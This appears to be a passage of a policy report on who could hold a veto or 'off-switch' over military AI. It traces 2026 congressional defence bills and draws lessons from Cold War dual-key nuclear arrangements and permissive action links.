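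On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the annual defence authorization act, which sets military policy. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the draft to the dispute with the Pentagon. The draft contains Slotkin's three bans but not her waiver, and the Arms Control Association finds its protection against domestic surveillance less specific than other senators' proposals. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise an AI weapon, intervene and end its use of force, so the off-switch would stay with the military. Neither the draft nor any of the senators' bills appears to give a key to a body outside the Pentagon.

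The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It orders a revision of Directive 3000.09 and would extend the directive to AI that materially influences decisions to use force, including language models that recommend targets. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. MeriTalk reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's total cost. The Senate bill contained limits on military AI, and most of the senators who had proposed such limits were Democrats. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include strong guardrails.

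This is fair evidence that legislatures act slowly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. When Congress has to pass a law to ban particular uses, delay favours the armed forces, which can do as they like until it passes. O'Keefe's default ban, once enacted, would reverse this, because the system would stay switched off while Congress was deadlocked and the president would have to win Congress's consent to use it. Leaving the system off is tolerable for software that searches Americans' records, since investigators managed without it before, but it would be reckless for missile defence, where an enemy would gain from every month of deadlock.

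## Dual-key arrangements: two governments and one weapon

Congress has not yet given any outsider a key to a military AI system. But in the late 1950s and early 1960s, Britain, Italy and Turkey accepted nuclear missiles that they could not fire as intended without an American officer. West Germany and other allies took American warheads for their aircraft, rockets and guns on similar terms. Declassified papers show what these governments got in return and how well the controls worked.

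### Thor in Britain

In March 1957 Britain and the United States agreed in principle that the Americans would supply missiles with a range of 1,500 miles for British forces to operate. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, Washington wanted the missiles in place quickly. According to Twigge and Scott, the Labour opposition complained that ministers knew too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and had too little control over them. The British government asked for a clause on missiles at American bases that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

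The two governments signed the Thor agreement on 22 February 1958. It made launching the missiles "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Days earlier, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had asked President Eisenhower to drop two clauses. One would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely, and the other would have let American crews man the first squadron if British crews were not ready.

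Britain already had a promise that it would decide jointly with the United States on the use of American bases on its territory. Macmillan told Parliament that this promise covered any emergency use of the bases, not only nuclear use (Hansard, 1960). No device enforced the promise, whereas under the Thor missile arrangement a British officer held a key.

The Royal Air Force ran all 60 missiles. James Ramey, the staff director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, described the missiles as foreign-owned and the warheads as American-owned (Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*). At the first operational squadron, an American detachment kept custody of the warheads, maintained them and waited for the American order to release them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A launch would have gone as follows:

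1. Each government sent its own order. The American one went from Strategic Air Command through an air division in Britain to the squadron, and the British one from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command.
2. The crew checked the equipment and the target data and started the countdown.
3. They rolled back the shelter, raised the missile and fuelled it. They could pause with the missile upright and eight minutes from launch, or fuelled and two minutes from launch.
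4. They switched the missile to its own power supply.
5. When authenticated launch codes arrived, the officers turned their keys. The British key set off the launch and the American key armed the warhead.

The whole sequence took 15 minutes. If the mechanism worked, British officers acting alone could at most have launched an unarmed missile, and an American acting alone could have armed the warhead but not launched the missile.

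The original plan also protected the American veto by having the Americans store the warheads away from the missiles and fit them only in a crisis. This would have taken 57 hours from the store at Lakenheath or 24 hours from the main missile bases, but British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. With the warheads already fitted, the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes. This explains the 1960 decision to keep them fitted, which left the veto depending almost entirely on the key.

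In 1960 a British launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a Thor missile, and engineers had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that devising ways round dual control was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses. Twigge and Scott think British crews might just possibly have armed their missiles without the Americans, but find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch. The side with more people at the missile therefore had the safer veto, and a developer whose lock sits on a military network would be on the smaller side, like the lone American.

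The keys also controlled only the firing of the missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the American authorities. The American key could not have stopped him from doing this, even though an enemy could have read it as preparation for an attack.

### Jupiter in Italy and Turkey

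The United States placed 30 similar missiles, called Jupiters, in Italy and 15 in Turkey. As with the Thors, launching them required both an American and a local officer, but the Jupiters came under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe. General Lauris Norstad, who held that post, also commanded the American forces in Europe, so both the alliance's order and the American one would have come from him.

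Samofatov argues in *Italy in the European Security System during the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the missiles raised Italy's international standing considerably. But Italy did not keep them for long. To end the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy made a secret deal with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that included removing the Jupiters from Turkey. In the following months his administration quietly persuaded Italy and Turkey to give up their missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Jupiters left Italy on 1 April 1963.

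An ally that relies on a supplier's weapon can also lose it when the supplier ends support, even if neither government refuses to turn its key. The United States paid for Thor's maintenance for five years, and on 1 May 1962 it announced that it would end support after October 1964 (*PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile*). Britain decided that July to retire the missiles, mainly because they were expensive and could not survive a Soviet first strike.

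### American warheads on allied aircraft and rockets

In December 1957 NATO's leaders decided to stock American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American units would hold the warheads until the President authorised their use, then hand them to allied crews. According to a State Department memorandum of 28 February 1961, the agreements with each ally made custody "the responsibility of the United States" without explaining how it would work, and did not commit the United States to release the weapons at any particular time. An ally could therefore train and pay for nuclear forces for years with no assurance of receiving a warhead.

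The programme grew quickly. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that in May 1962 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, told members of Congress that the United States had sent about 500 warheads to Europe for allied forces by the previous year. He expected the total to reach roughly 1,580 by July. Gilpatric agreed that selling allies the aircraft and missiles had created a strong commitment to supply the warheads, and conceded that this was "putting the cart before the horse". That commitment made it hard for the United States to withhold warheads from its allies, although it could still refuse to release them for use.

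How much control an American custodian had depended on how quickly the weapon had to be ready. The Pentagon's internal account, the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), describes the arrangements around 1960:

| Allied weapon | Normal state in peacetime | What the American custodian kept |
|---|---|---|
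| Honest John rocket, 8-inch howitzer | Warhead or shell in storage | The whole warhead; once fitted, the nuclear capsule or arming plug |
| Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile | Some missiles on launchers with warheads fitted | The arming plug, the motor igniters and control of the firing console |
| Thor and Jupiter missiles | Warhead fitted | Control of the final launch step |
| Strike aircraft on alert | Bomb attached, ready in 15 minutes | A guard on the ground |

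A custodian who kept the arming plug had something close to a lock, since nobody could detonate the weapon without the plug. A guard beside an aircraft had weaker control and could only try to stop the pilot from taking off.

### Why Congress called custody fictional

By 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress had set up in 1946 to oversee the nuclear programme, doubted that these arrangements were legal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. In 1958, when the administration wanted the law loosened so that it could cooperate more with allies, officials had assured the committee that they would keep warheads separate from aircraft and missiles.

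The Act never mentioned "custody". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles seems to have introduced the word when he offered warheads to NATO in 1957. The military took custody to mean that getting at a weapon without authority would require "an act of force", but did not specify how much force.

The argument became serious in February 1960 over a plan to put Genies, small nuclear rockets for shooting down bombers, on British fighters before a war had started. Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, could accept that the Americans had custody of a rocket on a parked aircraft, but not "after the wheels are up". Guarding a parked aircraft was almost the same as guarding a bunker. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the Americans lost exclusive custody as soon as they attached a weapon to an allied aircraft or missile. He proposed a law to allow joint possession, with Congress approving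 each arrangement.

The Pentagon replied that readiness sometimes ruled out stricter controls. It would have a custodian withhold a vital part whenever this would not badly delay the weapon, but removing a part from a Thor or Jupiter missile would have slowed the launch too much and might have made the missile less safe. The Pentagon conceded that two keys meant joint control of the missile, but insisted that the custodian's control of the launch gave the United States "full possession of the weapon". The State Department agreed and added that the President had constitutional authority to let armed allied aircraft take off when an attack was imminent. The Genie plan lapsed that summer for lack of money, which left the legal question open.

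The Pentagon confused a veto with possession. Refusing to turn a key does not stop somebody from seizing the missile, the warhead and the key. The Pentagon's argument about speed was stronger. If an attack could arrive within minutes, an allied squadron whose bombs were stored far away would add little to NATO's defence.

In November and December 1960, Holifield led a group from the committee through 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. They found complete weapons on allied aircraft and missiles on alert. Norstad had decided on this in January 1960 and put it into effect in July, and the committee complained that nobody had told it beforehand. Its report said that the State and Defense Departments had "failed to comply with the intent" of the Atomic Energy Act. It also objected that military officers had settled the important terms among themselves instead of leaving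 them to agreements between governments and review by Congress.

In its appraisal of the report, the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) noted that the committee had long worried that American custody was "fictional." Americans possessed the weapons on paper, but they had already attached some to machines that foreign crews operated. At a closed hearing in September 1962, Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer that the United States had kept "just a token custody" and that he feared a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable country (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Executive Session*, 1962). At one base, the group had found that the link to Norstad's headquarters in Paris ran over commercial telephone lines.

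The report embarrassed the State Department, which had defended the arrangements in 1960. In a February 1961 memorandum, the department admitted that the Pentagon had sent it the detailed custody agreements only on 30 January. Norstad had objected the previous summer when the department tried to send someone to look at the bases. The Pentagon now wanted the department to accept that custody abroad was the business of military commanders. The memorandum argued that the department should instead ask the President for authority to supervise the arrangements and visit sites regularly, because the military would keep pressing for small changes to improve readiness.

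Kennedy shared some of the committee's doubts. He wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law", as the National Security Archive quotes him, and he stopped sending new ones to allied forces until officials had plans for coded locks. At the May 1962 briefing, officials conceded much of the committee's case when they said that detailed publicity about the alert aircraft would be undesirable at least until those locks had made American custody "more effective".

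### What France refused and what Italy wanted

France would not allow American nuclear weapons on its territory, for any country's forces, unless it had primary control of them. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that France also demanded equal treatment in nuclear matters and was determined to build its own weapons at any cost. Outside France, French forces still accepted the American terms, and had agreements to use warheads that Americans held in West Germany. In September 1961 Congress held a hearing on a cooperation agreement that France had negotiated with the United States (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961)). France, then, objected to a foreign veto at home, and could maintain that objection because it expected to have its own bomb.

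Italy was at first much more accommodating. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* finds that neither Italy nor West Germany objected when the United States wanted to store nuclear weapons on their soil, or even asked when or how it might use them. The American embassy in Rome reported in September 1961 that Italy had let weapons in under informal arrangements and had never asked how many there were (State Department (1961)).

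By then, however, Italy wanted to be consulted on the number of weapons in the country and to have a written "consent for use" agreement. The Jupiter agreement already required Italy's consent before anyone fired those missiles. Italy wanted the same right over the other American weapons on its territory, without asking the Americans to give up their veto.

Washington resisted. The State Department (1961) warned in a July telegram that no other stockpile agreement contained such a promise, and that other allies might demand one if they heard of it. Those allies might then ask for "physical operational control procedures" to enforce it, which could slow NATO's response in an emergency. Washington preferred to argue that Italy already had a say through NATO's procedures, although an American commander ran them.

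The embassy in Rome thought this was a mistake. The ambassador and Norstad felt the United States could not legitimately refuse the request, though Norstad hoped Italy would settle for "consultation" instead of "agreement". By January 1962 the embassy was able to send Washington the texts of a stockpile agreement and a separate "consent" agreement.

### NATO's arrangement today

The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in Europe, some of them for allied aircraft to carry. Estimates for 2025 put the total at 125 to 130 B61 bombs, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and Britain. Most are for American aircraft or have no unit assigned to them. The four bases where Belgian, German, Italian and Dutch pilots train to drop them hold perhaps 40 to 60.

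Americans guard the bombs in underground vaults, and the United States keeps the codes that unlock them. Kristensen, in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, lists the American munitions squadrons at the allies' air bases. In a war, the President would have to authorise the bombs' use and send the codes, and the allied government would have to let its aircraft take off. Either government can therefore prevent allied pilots from dropping American bombs, but neither can stop the other from using weapons that the other controls alone.

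The allies do not seem to complain much about the American veto, but they have argued for decades over how far Washington must consult them before any nuclear strike. NATO has kept its consultation procedure vague to avoid a split. Some eastern members have opposed removing the bombs because they would take it as a sign of weaker American commitment. Germany ordered 35 American F-35 fighters in 2022 to keep its nuclear role, which suggests it would rather have bombs under an American lock than no bombs.

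The host countries' silence doesn't prove that they like the arrangement, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars them from acquiring nuclear weapons or taking control of anyone else's. Demanding the codes would put them in conflict with the treaty. Without the American veto, the sharing would be much harder to defend as legal.

### How far the bargain applies to an AI developer

Allies accepted a foreign veto mainly because it came with a weapon they could not otherwise get. Without the Jupiter, Italy and Turkey would have had no nuclear missiles. Britain had its own bombers and bombs, and could accept an American key on Thor because the missile only added to its forces. Its defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, said that Thor was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent".

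The Pentagon would also gain a capability by accepting a lock on a developer's model, but it has other sellers, such as OpenAI. A developer could insist on a lock only if its model did something important that no rival's could. The Pentagon would then depend on the developer for a capability it could not replace, which is what it fears. It might accept the British solution, using a locked model for some work alongside an unlocked one from another supplier, but the lock would then prevent little, because commanders could switch to the unlocked model.

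Dual keys also protected each government from the other, which gave both a reason to accept the other's veto. Britain worried that the Americans might start a nuclear war from British soil, and the Americans worried that an ally might use their warheads without permission. The Pentagon has no similar fear that Anthropic will order an air strike, so a second key would give it nothing it doesn't already have as the user. It does fear that the company will change the model, but it already holds a veto over that, because no new version of Claude goes onto its networks without its approval. The Pentagon would therefore get nothing in return for accepting a developer's lock unless the company offered something else, such as more say in training the military version.

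The written terms also differ. The Thor and Jupiter agreements bound two governments, and neither could cancel the other's rights by passing a law. A developer has only a contract, which Congress can override, and Judge Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Even written terms between states are not fully reliable, since officers on European bases changed what custody meant in practice while the agreements stayed the same.

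The most serious difference is that both key holders were states. An American custodian on a British base was a serving officer who answered to his own President. If British troops had taken his key, they would have attacked an ally that Britain needed for its defence. The Pentagon relied on this in 1960 when it argued that gaining access to a weapon would require breaking an international agreement as well as using force. A company has no such protection from its own government, which can prosecute its executives or try to compel it under laws such as the Defense Production Act. The developer would be weakest when an outside lock is most needed, which is when the country's leaders give an unlawful order.

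A state also has a better claim than a company to share the decision. The United States had troops in Europe and a treaty duty to defend its allies, so it would have suffered from a wrong decision to fire or to hold back. It had its own intelligence about the enemy, and voters could remove the President. A developer's employees would suffer in a war like other citizens, but the company would have no such intelligence and would not answer to voters. The American officer with the Thor key meets the tests of legitimacy better than a company would, though he too would not have answered to the people he left undefended if he refused to turn it.

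Dual-key history therefore gives little support for a lock held by a developer over its own government. It is much more relevant to an AI model that one government supplies to another. Suppose the United States let a European army run an American model for air defence, on chips that needed regular licences from an American official. The European government would face much the same choice as Italy in 1961. It could accept the American veto and ask for written rights of its own, including notice before the Americans withdrew a licence or changed the model. Or it could follow France and pay for a model that no foreign government can lock, even if that model is worse for some years.

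## Permissive action links: why armed forces resisted locks and then took them

By 1960 Congress knew that a few American guards could not stop an allied squadron from taking off with American bombs. The remedy was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock built into the weapon. The American military opposed PALs, then installed them, but left some weapons without them for decades. Armed forces would raise many of the same objections to a lock on military AI controlled by an outside party.

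### How the lock works

A nuclear weapon detonates only if electrical power reaches its detonators. A PAL blocks that power until someone enters the right code. Much of the design is still secret, and outsiders have pieced together what they know from declassified papers and testimony to Congress.

The earliest PALs were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes came next, and later models used six-digit and then twelve-digit codes. In one early version, two custodians each knew half the code, so neither could unlock the weapon alone. Once they had entered it, the switch took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to work.

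Later models also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and it then has to go back to the factory. If a weapon with a six-digit code allowed five attempts, a thief guessing at random would have five chances in a million of unlocking it. One weapon can recognise several codes, so a headquarters can unlock a group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked. Other codes relock the weapon, test the lock or serve only for training.

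The newer locks have a tamper-resistant casing that makes the weapon useless if someone tries to break in instead of guessing the code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". In 1987 two specialists reported the belief that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. An admiral who testified to Congress in 1976 claimed only that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation.

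Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, studied PALs to see what designers of other locks could learn from them. He admits that he still knows nothing definite about how they work, but he concludes that anyone who wants to control access should find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. Guards would have to watch for someone stealing a bomb from a bunker, seizing it on a runway or flying off with it. But every route to a nuclear explosion passes through the detonators, so one lock on that path covers them all. The lock also works whatever happens to the equipment around it, and nobody can learn the code by studying how the lock is built. This lesson helps an AI engineer only if a model has such a path.

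A PAL is separate from the devices that prevent accidents, though both work by keeping a circuit open. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains that a safety device should release as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. A PAL should release as soon as possible after the proper authority has given permission, so that it doesn't delay the crew. The code can therefore go out well before anyone fires, and a later communications failure does no harm. Sandia, the government laboratory that developed the PAL, kept the two kinds of device apart in the hardware and assigned them to different teams.

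### From Sandia's switch to Kennedy's order

The PAL began as a safety device. Many warheads stay unarmed until their sensors detect the acceleration or fall of a real flight. Soldiers put nuclear demolition charges in place by hand, so there is no flight to detect. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented a switch that responded instead to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon.

Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. That December he joined the congressional tour of European bases as scientific adviser. At a German airfield, the group asked a young American sentry how he would stop a pilot from taking off with a bomb without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. When Agnew came home, he suggested that Sandia's switch could solve the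 problem better than the sentry.

Three official committees studied the idea over the next year or so. Some of their members wanted no new hardware because they believed guards and fences were enough. But in March 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, warned of a "finite probability" that a warhead would detonate by accident. He proposed an "interlock" that would keep each weapon unusable until someone with the key released it.

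The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, replied about two months later that the existing arrangements needed no change. In the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), the lawyer John Pender compared the two positions. The Chiefs assumed that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they thought balancing the two was mainly the military's job. Pender called this a false issue. He was most disconcerted by the impression that units in the field would fire "when and how they see fit" if they thought they were under attack, without waiting for the President.

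Pender saw limits in Stern's idea too. A simple mechanical lock would stop allied troops from using a weapon they had seized, but it would not stop an American commander who held the key from firing too soon. A remotely controlled electronic lock might prevent both and might eventually let the President control the final arming, but Stern thought it was years away. Neither kind would prevent seizure, but Pender expected a lock to remove the main motive for it.

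President Kennedy asked for urgent work on the problem in August 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened. The group he turned to, led by the retired general Earle Partridge, found the safeguards on weapons in American hands adequate. But it wanted more protection for weapons assigned to allied forces and thought "permissive links" would help, according to archive notes reprinted by OpEdNews.

#### Wiesner's five options

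Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices on 29 May 1962 in a paper attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He began with what a lock might be for, and ranked four aims from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from setting off a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
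3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Existing safeguards partly met the first aim. Meeting the last would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tampered with the lock, and nobody had yet developed one. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the troops who held the weapons.

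He then gave five options for a crash programme, each wider than the one before.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
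| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | As III, plus American forces' weapons in NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | As IV, plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the widest option on 6 June 1962. His order, usually called NSAM 160, covered all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". More than half of the money, $13.2 million, was for locks on weapons that American forces would fire. Kennedy also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the programme received the highest national priority in March 1963.

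Some weapons, including the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, still had no locks when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. Kennedy therefore had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiters rather than let anyone launch them without the President's permission. That order depended on a few Americans reacting in time on a base full of Turkish troops.

### Distrust

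American officers resented the idea that they needed to be locked out of their own weapons. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) attributes much of the resistance to politics. Senior generals thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and they took his order for the locks as a sign that he distrusted the military. Bellovin thinks they misread him, because the original worries were about the countries that hosted the weapons and about enemy troops overrunning the bases.

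The generals had better grounds for suspicion than Bellovin allows. Wiesner named "our own" forces alongside the allies in his third aim, and Kennedy passed over three cheaper options that would have exempted American units. Some officers also doubted their colleagues. Thomas Power headed Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, and a general who had served under him later said he used to worry that Power "was not stable".

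The dispute extended to the device's name. Stevens records that it was first called the "Prescribed Action Link" and that the services insisted on "Permissive". Bellovin gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link". "Prescribed" looks more likely, because Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy still used it in September 1962. In either case, officers could more easily accept a name that suggested permission than one that suggested a ban or an order.

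The change of name alone is unlikely to have satisfied the services if an outsider had kept the codes. The Joint Chiefs had been suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the chain of command. Wiesner replied that any level of command could hold the codes. If necessary, even the American officer guarding the weapon could hold them, and the unit would be exactly as ready as before. PALs therefore let senior commanders restrict junior ones, as armies routinely do, without involving anyone outside the chain of command.

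Donald Cotter and Leon Smith, the Sandia engineers who had first briefed Agnew, often flew from Albuquerque to Washington with a 25-pound kit to show officials the hardware. They then went to Europe to help American officers devise the system for storing and releasing codes. According to Stevens, two colleagues who followed them found extreme resentment among some of the officers there and managed to defuse part of it. Stevens worked at Sandia for three decades and may overstate how well its staff handled the officers, but he had no obvious reason to invent the resentment.

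### Reliability

The military's other objection was that a lock might keep a weapon from working in a war. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He warned that a device rushed into service could leave the United States "disarmed in effect". He accepted that locks were useful in some areas, but doubted that weapons strictly in American hands needed them.

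Holifield agreed with him on this, although his committee had done more than anyone to bring the locks about. He had wanted the locks to protect against spies, saboteurs and a revolt in an unstable country. He thought the White House had gone too far by putting them on weapons aboard American ships, where no foreigner could reach the weapons and the locks might cause delay. The committee had also warned Kennedy against fitting every type of weapon before anyone had experience of using the locks. People who favour a control in principle may object strongly once it applies to their own side.

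Wiesner had tried to answer two worries about reliability. One was that the lock might cause the weapon to fail, but the lock was simple, and he believed the experts now agreed that it would not make the weapon less likely to work. The other was that the code might not reach the unit, which was a problem of communications and management. A unit that was supposed to wait for an order to fire already needed a working link to its headquarters, and the code could travel over the same link. If the link looked likely to fail, commanders could release the code early.

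This is a good argument, but it depends on commanders actually waiting for orders. Pender had suspected in 1961 that many units planned to fire on their own judgment once headquarters fell silent. The lock would prevent any such unit from firing without orders, which was both the loss of reliability that Lemnitzer feared and the control that Kennedy wanted.

Wiesner's confidence in the equipment proved only partly justified. Stevens reports that the batteries and chargers that powered the locks became unreliable, and Sandia's engineers had to work on them with the units in Europe. The weapons themselves were not at fault, but that distinction would have mattered little to a crew with a flat battery. Communications improved. Lemnitzer told the committee that a new defence agency was concentrating on them and that better systems would be working within months.

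According to Bellovin, the generals finally accepted locks because locks let them move small nuclear weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Spreading the weapons out also made them harder to destroy in a surprise attack. Locks could therefore improve readiness as well as safety, because they allowed a deployment that would otherwise have been reckless. Kennedy had added a more immediate incentive when he stopped sending new weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way.

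It is hard to tell how far this bargain persuaded the generals and how far they simply obeyed the presidential order of June 1962. Bellovin names no general who changed his mind. But under an order alone, the military would probably have adopted locks more slowly and grudgingly, as it did for weapons where it saw no benefit in them.

### Where acceptance stopped

PALs brought the greatest benefit where allied troops or an enemy could get at the weapons, but even there installing them took far longer than Wiesner's two years. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had no PALs and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. The programme took two more years to finish. As late as 1981, about half the American weapons in Europe had only mechanical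 combination locks, a stopgap Wiesner had proposed for some bombs.

The US Navy resisted locks on its submarine missiles the longest. No foreigner can reach the missiles at sea, and a code might never get through to a submerged boat. The Navy relied instead on a procedure that needed several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. According to Bellovin, the missile submarines had a coded control by 1997, some 35 years after Kennedy's order.

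The Air Force also put readiness ahead of a device that didn't fit its equipment. A new version of the B61 bomb had two separate safeguards against accidental detonation. One needed a special signal, which the ageing F-4 fighters that would carry the bomb in Europe could not send in flight. Stevens argued that ground crews should send the signal when they entered the PAL code, but the Air Force chose to leave the bombs on alert without the safeguard. Although this was a safety device and not a PAL, the case shows what can happen when users decide for themselves whether a protection is worth the inconvenience.

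Britain declined to put PALs on its own weapons. It had less to gain from them than the United States did, since it was not handing its bombs to foreign squadrons.

The United States offered permissive action link technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", a phrase Bellovin quotes. The army, the KGB security service and a political officer shared control of the weapons. A former Soviet general has implied that his country also used technical controls at some point, so the Soviets may not have relied on people alone. Still, a state with a large enough security service could get some of the same protection from people, an option that an armed force loses if it replaces them with AI.

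### The code of eight zeros

A lock can also be installed and do very little. The Minuteman, the main American long-range missile, sat in silos in the United States, where no ally could seize it, so a lock would guard mainly against the American crews. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles later received a coded control, but Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argues in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that it was a sham. He claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary from 1961 to 1968, told Blair he had believed at the time that the locks were in force.

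The Air Force denied this ten years later, when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Air Force as saying that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches in the launch centre "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to unlock the missiles but none for entering a code. By 1978 that step had been added. Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, according to which the command needed to remove the unlocking code from each launch centre to end its "independent launch capability". The code would then arrive with the order to fire.

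The manuals give the switch setting for normal conditions, but the claim that the switches stayed at zero during a launch comes from Blair, who bases it on his own service. One of the manuals also mentions a "secure code" that the panel supplied once the crew turned the switch. The Air Force's denial might therefore be literally true if the zeros were only a setting on the panel and the missile received a different number.

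SAC's own history is strong evidence for the rest of Blair's claim, and it matters more than the argument over the digits. Before 1977 the crew had everything it needed to unlock the missiles, so the code added almost no protection against the crew. HuffPost cites the National Museum of the US Air Force, which describes other barriers: safes, verified codes and keys that two people had to turn together. These protected much better against one rogue officer than against two working together.

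Blair thought SAC feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorised one. In an oral history for the National Park Service, he recalled that a crew could decode an order, open the safe and fire its missiles in 60 seconds. A missile force that expected to launch before enemy warheads landed had reason to dislike an extra code, especially one that might not arrive.

The change in 1977 came about because SAC wanted to save money by having fewer crews. The remaining officers would have to serve more often, so SAC proposed letting one member of each pair sleep on duty. That meant relaxing the rule that two people must always watch each other, and a real code could make up for it. In his 2025 comments, Bellovin gives a different reason, that Blair "blew the whistle to Congress". Both accounts could be partly right, but the official history supports the first. Bellovin also accepts the story of the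 zeros, but he has never held a security clearance, so his agreement adds little to Blair's evidence.

The military adopted a working lock on Minuteman when the lock let it do something it wanted to do, much as it had in Europe. For years before that, the secretary of defense believed in a safeguard that hardly existed. Stevens noticed a related weakness in the 1960s, when nobody had a procedure for promptly checking whether units had installed new safety equipment.

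### Who held the codes

PALs never gave a veto over the use of nuclear weapons to Sandia, the Atomic Energy Commission laboratory that developed them. The commission's strongest form of control had been custody of the weapons, but by the time Agnew proposed the lock, presidential directives had left it with custody of less than 10 per cent of the stockpile, according to a paper Belk sent in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. Kennedy's order gave the commission money to build locks and asked it to do more research, but did not ask it to hold the keys.

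The codes have stayed with the government's own defence organisations. In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force code controller explains that the codes for today's Minuteman missiles come from the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and US Strategic Command, a military headquarters. For American weapons in American hands, a PAL enforces the orders of the user's own leaders. It can stop a captain, a thief or perhaps a general, but not a president, because the system exists to deliver the codes when the president gives the order.

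Unlike American forces, a German or Turkish squadron was subject to a true outside lock, but the United States government held the code, owned the bomb and had agreed terms with the squadron's own government. Neither arrangement would be a precedent for a company that locked its own government out of an AI model.

PALs are a much better precedent for a lock that the armed forces hold themselves than for one held by an outside party. The Pentagon might welcome a lock of its own on AI for the same reason it came to welcome PALs near the front. If an enemy could not use the model on a captured drone, commanders could send the drone further forward. A developer could design that lock, as Sandia designed the PAL, but would have no say over its use once the military had the codes.

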